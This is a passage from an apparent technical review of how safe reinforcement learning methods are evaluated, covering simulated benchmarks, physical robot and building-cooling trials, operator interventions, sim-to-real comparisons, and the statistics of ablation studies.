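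EVO was tested on four navigation tasks and four running tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and ten million training steps. On the navigation tasks, the untrained policies exceeded the limit, but EVO quickly brought the cost below it and kept it there. On the running tasks, EVO stayed below the limit throughout. Its returns were comparable to CPO's, though CPO had a higher return on one goal task, where it exceeded the limit. WCSAC, which assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks.

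Gao and colleagues describe these results as zero constraint violations, but they base this on curves of average cost, which can hide the high-cost episodes that EVO is meant to prevent. They don't separately report CVaR or the violation rate, which here is the share of episodes with a cost above 25.

A combined score does use the violation rate, dividing the average return during training by the rate plus a constant. EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks, but often by a small margin. On the easier goal task with a car, it scored 0.267, compared with 0.212 for the runner-up and 0.169 for CPO. The five methods' scores on each task add up to about 1. If each score is a method's share of the total, a method with no violating episodes should be much further ahead, unless the constant is large.

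The main comparison also omits a simple alternative, CPO trained with a limit below 25. In Tetteh and Fleming's single-seed runs, lowering the target was enough to give a Lagrangian method a safe tail on two running tasks. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of EVO's gain comes from modelling extreme costs and how much from aiming for a lower average.

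## Evidence from physical robots and deployed controllers

Every failure rate estimated in simulation depends on the simulator and on an assumed distribution of conditions. A physical test depends on neither, though it covers only one machine in one place. It can include problems the experimenter didn't think of, such as sensor drift, worn parts, late commands and human interference. But a real machine runs far fewer episodes than a simulator, and experimenters cannot schedule extreme conditions such as heatwaves. An operator who sees trouble coming will also usually stop the machine before the failure that the experimenter wants to count.

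### Constrained policies on real robots

The newest hardware results come mostly from short demonstrations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained under constraints in simulation and then run, without further training, on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone flew between waypoints without colliding. The method is meant to satisfy its constraints with high probability throughout training, but training took place in simulation, so that property alone doesn't make the real robots safe.

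In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a policy from safe reinforcement learning committed 10.04 violations per second on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. A safety filter that enforces limits on joint position, speed, torque and collisions reduced the rate to 0.80 per second, which is still 48 per minute. On a Kinova robot arm, the filter eliminated violations. The test also included aggressive speed commands, the closest these demonstrations come to an extreme condition. Violations could shut the humanoid down, and it ran for longer with the filter. As with the hopping robot that fell early, a count per run would have made the unfiltered policy look safer than it was, because it had less time to commit violations.

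*SafeDojo* (2026) reports results on five tasks with a real Franka arm, where its method succeeded in 76% of trials and succeeded safely in 70%. About one success in thirteen was unsafe. Both rates were the highest among the methods compared, but the paper advises caution because the number of trials was modest. If each task had ten trials, for example, the six-point gap would amount to three trials.

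In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a physical robot, so the violations during training were real. They used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, which has delicate, cable-driven arms. Using overhead camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. One policy performed the task while a neural network estimated the probability that a proposed action would lead to a future violation. When the estimate was too high, a second policy, the recovery policy, took over to reduce the risk. They trained the network and the recovery policy on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained violations, before the robot started learning the task.

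Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method, running each three times. They scored each method by its total successes plus one, divided by its total violations plus one. Only collisions counted as violations, and each collision ended the episode. Takeovers by the recovery policy did not count. Recovery RL's score was about three times that of the next best method. A robot that does nothing would score 1, the same as one with 50 successes and 50 violations, but separate counts showed that Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than the other methods. The robot started from only two positions, and the test included no deliberately extreme conditions.

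Even counting collisions was less certain than in a simulator, because Thananjeyan and colleagues trained another neural network to recognise them from the robot's readings. They judged success by the robot's estimate of its position, which the cables can make slightly inaccurate, and the task allowed an error of only 2 mm.

### Months of control in real buildings

Heating and cooling systems allow longer trials, because most mistakes only waste energy or make people uncomfortable. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested two controllers for a heat pump's thermostat, each for a month, in an occupied house in Indiana. One used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the house and replans at every step. The other used reinforcement learning, starting from historical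 data instead of a simulator and adapting as it ran.

Model predictive control saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy compared with a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%), and reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%), both after correcting for the weather. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't show which controller saves more.

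The clearest sign of harm was three reports of discomfort from the occupants under reinforcement learning, one soon after it started and two midway through the month. Model predictive control kept comfort acceptable. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, so part of its saving may have come from providing less heat. Its reward combined temperature errors with energy use, and no separate constraint prevented it from trading comfort for energy savings. The house is in a cold climate, but a one-month trial may not include a severe cold spell. The trial was still long for this field, since the four earlier residential trials that Mulayim and colleagues found lasted 43 days in total.

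Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran larger trials on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and the sensor readings covered by 24 further constraints, such as a maximum water temperature. For an upper limit u, the controller kept only combinations with

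$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. The controller therefore left a wider margin where the networks disagreed. It usually chose the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement, and 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain one.

For three months at each site, this controller alternated daily with a rule-based one from Trane, a building management company. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The reinforcement learning controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based one on the campus and 13% less at the other site. Trane had already tuned the rule-based controller for the trials, so the savings over a typical plant's controller may be larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement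 Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two live field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout.

Luo and colleagues measured violations by recording how often each sensor constraint held. The new controller met the constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based one. This baseline is useful because the building managers had never written down their constraints so precisely before, and some turned out to be stricter than normal operation. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the constraints that were too tight. But relaxing a limit during a trial can lower the violation rate without any change in the controller's behaviour.

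The trials also exposed the controller to sensor faults. In one case, the main water supply had a limit of 45°F, and the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. This worked well if the main sensor was correct, but if it was the faulty one, the water would have been too warm without any recorded violation.

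### Counting interventions

The cooling plants' rule-based controller took over automatically if the new one exceeded a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the new controller off, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand. These sensible precautions cut the worst violations short, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often they were needed. If the analysis treated these changes of controller like the daily ones, it also left out the two hours after each, when the plant may still have been recovering.

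An experimenter can at least report how much the interventions might be hiding. Suppose that v out of n runs end in a violation and an operator cuts short another i runs before any violation. Then, for these runs,

$$\frac{v}{n} \;\le\; \text{violation rate without interventions} \;\le\; \frac{v+i}{n}$$

With two violations and eight interventions in 100 runs, the violation rate without the interventions would be between 2% and 10%. Dropping the interrupted runs gives 2 out of 92, or 2.2%, but assumes they would have been as safe as the others, which is unlikely if the operator intervened because they looked dangerous.

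The range of possible failure rates can be very wide in small tests. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes six real flights in which a small aircraft had to reach a stationary virtual target. The controller had no cost limit, and the pilot interrupted it in two flights just before it reached the target. Even if the other four flights were perfect, the failure rate for the six could be anything from zero to a third, depending on whether the interrupted flights count as failures. The flights also revealed behaviour the simulator could not show, because simulated episodes ended at the target. The real aircraft flew on, and in three flights it manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again.

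The reason for an intervention also matters. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a safety driver supervised a learned planner on the Las Vegas Strip. Without a safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory. This is weak evidence for the filter. Even if the filter did nothing, a rate of two takeovers for undesired behaviour per 8.8 miles would produce none in 6.9 miles about a fifth of the time. The mandatory takeovers also covered construction zones, bus stops and emergency vehicles, so the test left out some of the hardest situations.

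### Quiet trials and extreme conditions

A low intervention rate can simply reflect easy conditions, which makes it a poor guide to how a controller will cope with harder ones. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a real vehicle that learned to drive while a person took over when necessary. Takeovers became less frequent between 10,000 and 40,000 training steps. At around 50,000 steps, the researchers introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped before falling again.

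In the cooling trials, each controller ran for about 45 days per site. By the calculation for clean records, 45 days without a serious failure would rule out only daily failure rates above about 6%, and only for days with similar conditions. If a one-day emergency, such as extreme heat combined with a broken pump, occurs once in ten years on average, the chance that it falls on one of the new controller's days in a three-month trial is about 1 in 80.

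The season also limits the evidence. Luo and colleagues ran the trials in the "shoulder season" between warmer and cooler weather, and they argue that the variety of conditions makes the results more likely to hold all year. But the controller saved less energy when outdoor temperature and cooling demand were high, probably because it has fewer choices when equipment is running close to full capacity. The overall savings figure is weighted by how much of each kind of weather occurred during the trial, so it could be lower in a hotter year. Running close to full capacity could also make constraints harder to meet, and a trial in a mild season would barely test this.

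Engineers can sometimes create extreme conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a modified F-16 fighter jet with a safety filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. The commands came from a human rather than a learned policy. The test team also chose the manoeuvres, so the 14 successes don't give a failure rate for normal flying. The flights still tested the limits far more directly than months of normal flying would.

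### The same controller in simulation and on hardware

If simulation predicted hardware results well, a few physical trials could justify relying on many simulated ones. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this at the IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition. Each team wrote a controller to fly a Crazyflie drone through a series of gates to a target. A flight succeeded only if it had no collisions or other constraint violations, and faster safe flights ranked higher. The table shows the safety and speed points of the three teams with the highest overall scores.

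| Stage | What varied | USTC | Ekuflie | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Nothing | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Level 1 | Mass and inertia | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Level 2 | Also gates and obstacles | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Level 3 | As level 2, with new values every episode | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Real flights | Real drone, altered gates and obstacles | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Ekuflie led the two hardest simulated levels but came last of the three teams on the real drone. Its controller solved a demanding optimisation problem at every step. The simulator set no strict time limit for this, but a real drone keeps flying while the computer calculates. The team thinks calculation and radio delays most likely kept the controller from sending commands at the planned rate, which slowed its flight. All three teams still earned efficiency points on hardware, which required a safe, complete flight.

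Teetaert and colleagues then compared ten simulated flights with ten real ones for each team. The paths looked similar, but USTC's real drone lagged a few seconds behind the simulated one. This gave it a large average position error, because the error is measured between positions at the same moment, but a delay need not cause a collision. Ten flights are also too few to compare violation rates. In 100 simulated runs of level 3, Ekuflie's controller had collisions in 2% and other constraint violations in 4%. If no run had both, ten real flights with the same rates would have a 54% chance of containing no violation.

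The real flights didn't test extreme conditions, since the layout stayed the same between episodes. The competition also provided little evidence about safe reinforcement learning, because all three teams relied mainly on conventional planning and control.

A comparison between simulation and reality also needs the same baseline in both. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a cooling controller by Silvestri and colleagues that, in simulation, matched an idealised model predictive controller on temperature but used 29% more energy. Over two months in a real building, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. Because the baselines differ, these results don't show whether the controller performed better or worse in the real building than in simulation.

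A physical robot adds little evidence if it only acts out a simulation. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a drone traced the path of a simulated spacecraft at a scale of 1.5 cm per simulated metre. A safety filter kept the spacecraft 10 metres from a collision, or 15 cm in the laboratory. The drone generally followed the path, which mainly shows that it could track a moving reference.

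Failures on hardware can also have different causes from those in simulation. In three of the simulated tasks in Recovery RL, the recovery policy was already in control during 58% to 98% of violations, so the system had detected the danger but failed to escape it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that, where recovery is hard to learn, the risk estimate could be used to call a human supervisor instead. But on the surgical robot, the estimate was below the alarm level when the violations happened, so no supervisor would have been called.

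*SPiDR* derives a limit on how much simulation can underestimate the real cost. If C_real is the expected cost on the robot and C_sim is the average over a set of simulators, then

$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}$$

Here D̄ is the average difference between the simulated and real outcomes of a step, L measures how strongly future cost depends on the state, and γ is the discount. At a discount of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large excess.

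*SPiDR* estimates D̄ from disagreement between simulators, because measuring it would require data from the real robot. During training, it adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state vary widely. The paper reports that this method met the constraints on two real robotic platforms without further training and did substantially better than the other methods tested. The penalty works best when the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same fault, such as a slack cable or a slow radio link, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small.

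## How ablation studies attribute gains to components

Most new safe reinforcement learning methods combine several ideas, such as a new penalty for safety violations, a new way of exploring and a new way of reusing old data. A comparison with older methods can show that the combination works better, but not which idea is responsible. To find out, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces a component and measures what changes. The result matters to anyone who wants to use the method on a robot, because every unnecessary component adds code, computing time and settings to tune.

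### Removing, adding and combining components

The usual ablation removes one component at a time from the full method. Another design starts from a plain baseline and adds one component at a time. A factorial design trains every combination, which takes 2ᵏ versions for k components. With five components and ten seeds per version, removing one component at a time takes 60 training runs, including ten of the full method, and the factorial design takes 320.

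The cheap design can miss components that do the same job. Suppose a method has two components, A and B, and the average episodic costs are as follows, with a cost limit of 25:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 23 |
| With A | 24 | 22 |

Removing component A from the full method raises the cost from 22 to 23, and removing component B raises it to 24, but removing both raises it to 60. An experimenter who ran only the first two tests would conclude that neither component matters much.

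Adding components to the baseline gives the opposite impression. A alone lowers the cost by 36 and B alone lowers it by 37. These add up to 73, but the two together lower it by only 38. The difference of 35 is the interaction between A and B, which measures how much their effects overlap. Calculating it requires results from all four versions.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, splits the 38 between the components. It averages what each component contributes over every order in which an experimenter could add them. If C(S) is the cost with the set of components S, the share of component i out of k is

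$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[C(S) - C(S \cup \{i\})\big]$$

Two components can be added in only two orders. A lowers the cost by 36 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes after B, so its share is (36 + 1)/2 = 18.5. B's share is (37 + 2)/2 = 19.5. The two shares add up to 38.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total gain, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and a component's share for the sum of two measures is the sum of its shares for each. The Shapley value gives every order of adding components equal weight, but often only one order is relevant. If a robot already has A, B adds only 2, although its share is 19.5. The calculation also assumes that every combination makes sense, which is false if B can't run without A. The shares depend on the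 measure too. If the measure is only whether the limit of 25 is met, either component is enough, so each gets half the credit.

Shapley shares also don't show how the components interact. Suppose instead that A detects danger and B reacts to it, so the cost stays at 60 with either one alone and falls to 22 with both. Each component's share is then 19, almost the same as before, but now removing either one returns the cost to 60. An experimenter who has the four costs should publish them, with the shares as a summary at most.

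Testing all combinations also gives a more precise estimate of each component's contribution. If each average cost has a standard error of s, the effect of a single removal has a standard error of about 1.4s. The Shapley share for two components has a standard error of s, because it averages two comparisons. The interaction is harder to measure, with a standard error of 2s. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 10 between seeds, s is about 3.2. An interaction of 35 would be obvious, but removal effects of 1 and 2 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

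### Return, tuning and training time

If an ablation reports only cost, a component can look useful because it makes the agent do less. Suppose the four versions in the example have returns of 30 with neither component, 28 with only A, 14 with only B and 13 with both. B looks slightly more useful than A on cost alone, but it accounts for 15.5 of the 17 points of lost return by the same Shapley calculation. Most designers would leave B out, because the version with only A meets the cost limit and has more than twice the return of the full method.

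The return must also exclude any reward that the component itself adds, such as the image bonus in Tetteh and Fleming's driving study. They trained two versions of CPO with this bonus, differing only in how they calculated the image score. The average returns in the training logs were 21.6 and 63.9, at similar costs, and every run of the second version scored far higher than every run of the first. With the bonus excluded, the average returns differed by less than 0.1.

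Unequal treatment can create a gain where there is none. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe what happened when they tried to replicate published comparisons from the original code. They found three kinds of inconsistency:

- Only the safe methods started their episodes from easier conditions.
- The ordinary methods had to learn how to continue after a crash that no real vehicle would survive.
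- Researchers had tuned the safe methods but left the ordinary ones at their default settings.

When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They don't say which papers they checked, so it's hard to judge how common the problem is. But their account fits the CRAX results, where changing one setting reversed a ranking.

Researchers usually tune the full method before an ablation, so removing a component may leave the others with unsuitable settings. If a component halves the cost signal, for instance, removing it doubles the effective penalty, and the agent may become too cautious. Keeping the settings fixed shows how much the tuned method depends on the component. Readers usually want to know whether a method without the component could do as well, and retuning every version with the same effort shows this.

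### Safety filters switched on and off

An experimenter can remove a safety filter during training or during evaluation. Suppose an agent trained without a filter takes an unsafe step in 10% of unfiltered episodes, and an agent trained with one does so in 40%. If the filter works perfectly, neither agent commits a violation while it is on, so an evaluation with the filter on would not show that training with it had produced the more dangerous policy.

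Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to isolate the effects of run time assurance, their term for safety filtering. With ten seeds per version, that makes 88 versions. They varied three things:

- **The type of filter.** An explicit filter uses a safe region that engineers define in advance, while an implicit one predicts whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe. Either type can intervene by handing control to the backup controller, which they call simplex, or by changing the agent's action as little as possible.
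- **The use of the filter in training.** The simplest version had no filter, and the next added a penalty for violations. Further versions introduced the filter and varied the penalties and whether the agent learned which action the filter had substituted.
- **The learning algorithm.** PPO learns only from the current policy's own experience, while SAC also reuses old data.

One ablation study of safety filters used established settings instead of tuning each version, ran each final policy 100 times, and did every evaluation both with and without the filter. It concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent comes to depend on it. Explicit simplex filters helped learning the most, and PPO benefited more than SAC from training with a filter. The study also found that a well-designed reward is essential, so a filter can't make up for a poor one. The difference between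 PPO and SAC may not hold for on-policy and off-policy algorithms in general, because the study tested only one of each type and the two differ in other ways too.

Agents can come to depend on a safety filter because of how training records their actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that algorithms like PPO have to record the action the agent proposed together with the outcome of the action the filter allowed. A proposal to fly into a wall can therefore earn a good reward because the filter steered the drone away, so the agent doesn't learn to stop making such proposals.

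Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied three changes to training, separately and in combination, on a simulated drone and a real Crazyflie. They filtered the agent's actions, started episodes only from states that the filter could keep safe, and penalised the agent for each correction. With u for the proposed action, ũ for the filtered one and α for the weight of the penalty, the penalised reward is

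$$r - \alpha\,\lVert u - \tilde{u} \rVert^2$$

Two of these changes, the filter and the safe start, depend on each other, like the detector and the reaction in the earlier example. The filter can't prevent a violation if an episode starts in an unrecoverable state, and a safe start doesn't stop the agent from leaving the safe region later. Only the two together guarantee that no violations occur during training, so removing either one in an experiment could make it seem responsible for the whole guarantee. The penalty for corrections provides no guarantee by itself, but it can make the agent rely less on the filter.

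The changes eliminated violations during training, sped up learning and improved final performance. They also reduced chattering, the jerky motion that occurs when a controller keeps choosing actions that the filter has to correct. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter stays on in use, so these performance gains apply to the policy and filter together. They acknowledge that a policy trained this way may perform poorly without the filter.

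Adding a safety filter only after training can also hurt performance. On the real drone, a PPO policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for violations followed its path badly once the filter was on, while a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly. If a system's filter will always run, evaluation with the filter on is therefore more relevant. Evaluation with it off shows what would happen if the filter failed, for example because its model of the drone was wrong.

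### Single removals in EVO

Gao and colleagues tested three components of EVO, the method that uses extreme value theory to leave a margin for high-cost episodes. They changed one component at a time and ran each version with six seeds.

One ablation of EVO replaced the fitted margin with a constant one. The agent still met the cost limit but earned less return, which the paper presents as evidence that the fitted margin gives a better trade-off. The constant-margin version is close to CPO with a lower cost limit, the baseline missing from the paper's main comparison. But too large a margin will always meet the limit and reduce return, so the comparison is fair only if the constant was tuned as carefully as the rest of EVO. Testing several constants would have shown whether a well-chosen one matches the fitted margin.

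They also tried replaying extreme samples no more often than other samples, and performance fell. They show both this result and the previous one as learning curves, without stating the size of either effect.

For the remaining component, the reuse of costs from earlier policies, they measured how much the fitted tail varied. Removing the component made the tail vary more, as their theory predicts. This shows that reusing costs makes the fit more stable, but not that the added stability improves return or reduces violations. In another of their experiments, EVO met its limit and performed well on a circling task even when each fit used only ten samples, so a noisier fit may do little harm there. On a goal task, it needed about 20 samples to meet the limit consistently, so the extra data may be more useful on that task.

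Gao and colleagues removed only one component at a time, so their ablations can't show whether a noisy fit would matter more or less without the preference for extreme samples.

### The missing version of OQ-SAC

The two main components of OQ-SAC, the method from Tetteh and Fleming's study of tail costs, are a penalty on the upper end of the predicted costs and optimistic exploration, which shifts each action slightly towards higher predicted return and lower predicted cost. Tetteh and Fleming removed each component separately on two running tasks. They removed the penalty by averaging all 16 predicted cost levels instead of the highest four, and removed the shift by setting its size to zero. The next table gives the return and CVaR 0.1, averaged over three seeds.

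| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 / 0 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Without the tail penalty | 2,948 / 0 | 1,246 / 0.5 |
| Without the action shift | 2,908 / 0 | 1,162 / 5.4 |
| Without either | not run | not run |

Every version was tail-safe for every seed, so neither component is necessary on these tasks as long as the other is present. The results are consistent with two explanations. The components might be interchangeable, like A and B in the earlier example, so that removing both would make the tail unsafe. Or neither might contribute anything, and the safe tail might come from the rest of the method. Tetteh and Fleming did not test a version without either component, which would distinguish between these explanations, and they state this limitation.

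The rest of the method could well be responsible. All three versions kept the hand-chosen penalty weight and replayed the highest-cost steps more often. SAC-Lag had an unsafe tail on both tasks, but it can't substitute for the missing version because it also lacks those features. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the fixed weight with a self-adjusting one on Ant, the return collapsed to −628 but the tail stayed safe, with a CVaR 0.1 of 6.1. In that run, the weight seems to have mattered more for return than for safety.

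The returns are weak evidence that OQ-SAC works better without its components. On Hopper, the gap of 369 between the full method and the version without the tail penalty is smaller than its standard error of about 480. On HalfCheetah, the reduced versions' slightly higher returns may come from extra training, since they trained for a million steps and the full method for only 500,000.

HalfCheetah was also an uninformative task for this ablation. All three versions had a CVaR 0.1 of exactly zero, which leaves no room for a component to help. A better test would be a task where the full method only just succeeds, such as Walker2d, where one of OQ-SAC's five seeds narrowly failed.

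### Image scores for a driving policy

In their driving study, Tetteh and Fleming made the most thorough attempt in this group to find out why a method works. They added three components to PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, all based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. CLIP compared pictures of the simulation with descriptions of good driving and of danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The policy never received the pictures. The idea was that the scores might warn of a collision before the simulator recorded any cost.

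The components entered training in different places. A bonus for good driving added to the reward r at each step, and a confidence gate κ, between 0 and 1, scaled the bonus:

$$\tilde{r} = r + 0.1\,\kappa\, s^{+}$$

Here s⁺ is the score for good driving. The danger score, averaged over a whole epoch to give s̄⁻, entered the update of the Lagrangian multiplier, which responded to

$$g = (\hat{J}_c - d) + 0.01\,(\bar{s}^{-} - 0.5)$$

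instead of to the excess cost alone.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the full method on three settings of the MetaDrive simulator. From easy to hard, traffic became denser and the map grew from three blocks to seven. They ran 50 episodes per policy and measured the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes with a cost above 100, which is four times the limit. They also trained five seeds per setting to test another version of the gate, but the change never took effect, so these runs accidentally replicated the full method.

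| Setting | Seeds per method | Baseline | Full method | Difference in points (95% interval) | Full method, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (5.3 to 35.3) | 25.2% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to 14.0) | 21.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 27.6% |

The catastrophe rate fell by more than a third on the hardest setting, where nine of the ten seeds improved, but it more than doubled on the easiest. Testing only the hardest setting could have made the method look like a clear success. Tetteh and Fleming have not identified what caused the increase on the easiest setting. The method made no detectable difference on a separate task in which a car has to reach a goal in a room with obstacles.

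The replication suggests that the improvement is smaller than it first appeared. Combining all 15 runs of the full method on the hardest setting gives a catastrophe rate of 22.1%, so the reduction shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to 9.5. On the easiest setting, the combined rate is 28.0%, still twice the baseline's. The baseline had no replication, so its figures could be equally far off.

Changing the descriptions made little difference to the pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tried two other sets, one of which described danger only as "the car is in an unsafe situation". With all three sets, the catastrophe rate was between 19% and 23% on the hardest setting and between 23% and 33% on the easiest. This makes it less likely that the results depend on a lucky choice of words, but all three comparisons use the same baseline runs, so they aren't independent.

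The MetaDrive experiments compared only the full method with the baseline, so they don't show which component caused the improvement. The gate probably had little effect. In videos from the hardest setting, its median value was between 0.90 and 0.98, so it let almost the whole bonus through nearly all the time. The bonus is therefore the most likely cause, though perhaps not for the intended reason. If the image score hardly changes from step to step, the bonus is nearly constant, which could reward a car for prolonging the episode instead of finishing it. Testing a version with a constant bonus of the same average size would check this, and would also help to explain the inactive episodes on the hardest setting, which came mostly from two of the ten seeds.

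### Replaying the multiplier

Tetteh and Fleming ruled out the multiplier term much more firmly, and mostly without new training runs. On FormulaOne, the danger score averaged 0.624, so the term added only 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.001 units of cost. By comparison, the average cost typically differed from the limit by about 15 across all the runs that used the term.

The term's small size alone doesn't prove that it is harmless, because the optimiser that adjusts the multiplier rescales its steps. In the first epoch, the average cost exceeded the limit by 45 in one run and 150 in another, yet the multiplier rose by the same amount in both. Only the sign of g matters on the first update, so a tiny term could have a large effect by changing that sign. Tetteh and Fleming checked 8,572 epochs from 189 runs, and the term never reversed the sign of a nonzero excess.

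They then recalculated the multiplier for every epoch from the recorded costs and danger scores, and the results matched the recorded values almost exactly. Removing the term from the calculation never changed the multiplier by more than 0.00036. This effect was negligible, since the multiplier finished at around 1 in the FormulaOne runs.

A replay like this removes the noise between seeds, because both calculations use the same data. It can't show how a slightly different multiplier would have changed the policy and therefore the later data. That requires retraining, which Tetteh and Fleming also did, on FormulaOne with three seeds. The final training cost was 40.2 with the term and 40.7 without it. These runs alone could not have detected a small effect, but together with the replay they are convincing evidence.

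The term also averaged the danger score over an epoch of 20,000 steps, which discarded all information about when the danger occurred. A better image model would not fix this design flaw. At most, the term can act like a slightly different cost limit.

The individual scores also gave no warning of collisions on FormulaOne. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether collision-free steps scored higher when a collision would follow within 1 to 40 steps. They measured the probability that a step before a collision scores higher than another step, which is 0.5 for a useless signal. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores were, if anything, lower before a collision. They did not repeat the test on MetaDrive, so the scores might give an early warning there, but there is no evidence for this in the study.

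### A baseline that reversed the result

The FormulaOne results show how much a measured gain can depend on the baseline, the version without the new components. Tetteh and Fleming ran two sets of baselines, both using PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian multiplier. One matched the full method's settings, with 40 rounds of learning per epoch and a starting multiplier of 0.001. The other used 10 rounds and started the multiplier at zero. The catastrophe rates below come from 20 episodes per policy and the mean costs from 50.

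| Version | Seeds | Catastrophe rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5 | 8.0% | 22.1 |
| Baseline, matched settings | 2 | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| Baseline, other settings | 3 | 18.3% | 108.6 |

The full method lowers the catastrophe rate by 10.3 points relative to the unmatched baseline but raises it by 5.5 points relative to the matched one. The two baselines are the same algorithm, yet their mean costs differ by a factor of ten, far more than the effect of any component in the study.

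A significance test doesn't prevent this mistake. The difference in mean cost between the full method and the unmatched baseline has a one-sided p-value of 0.018, which many papers would report as a significant improvement. The two sets of runs probably do differ, but the test can't separate the effect of the new components from the effect of the different settings. The matched baseline is the better comparison, but two seeds are too few to establish that the components do harm. No policy completed a stage of the track, so both comparisons provide little evidence about safe driving.

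One faulty run could have produced an equally misleading result. The run that had saved only its untrained policy was one of three without the multiplier term. In the evaluation of task progress, the two trained policies had an average cost of 21.6, but including the untrained one raised the average to 117.1. The version with the term averaged 22.6, so anyone who missed the error would have concluded that the term cut the cost by about 80%, when it had no effect.

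### What three seeds can prove

Tetteh and Fleming's test of the confidence gate shows the limits of a small ablation. They trained the method on FormulaOne with and without the gate, using three seeds each and changing nothing else. The final training costs were 23.2, 44.2 and 24.1 with the gate, and 53.9, 23.4 and 43.2 without it. The averages are 30.5 and 40.2, so the gate seems to lower the cost by about a quarter, but the costs vary widely between seeds and the two ranges overlap.

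A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap. If the gate had no effect, the labels "with" and "without" would be arbitrary, and any division of the six costs into two groups of three would be equally likely. There are 20 such divisions:

$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

In six of them, the group labelled "with" has an average at least as low as the one observed. The one-sided p-value is therefore 6/20, or 0.30, so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

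No result from three seeds per version could have given a p-value below 0.05. The most favourable outcome is that every run with the gate has a lower cost than every run without it. Exactly one of the 20 divisions looks like that, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however large the gap is. A two-sided test, which would also count an equally large gap in the other direction, can't go below 0.10. In general, the smallest one-sided p-value for groups of n₁ and n₂ runs is

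$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{n_1+n_2}{n_1}$$

| Runs in each group | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.05 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.018 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.004 |

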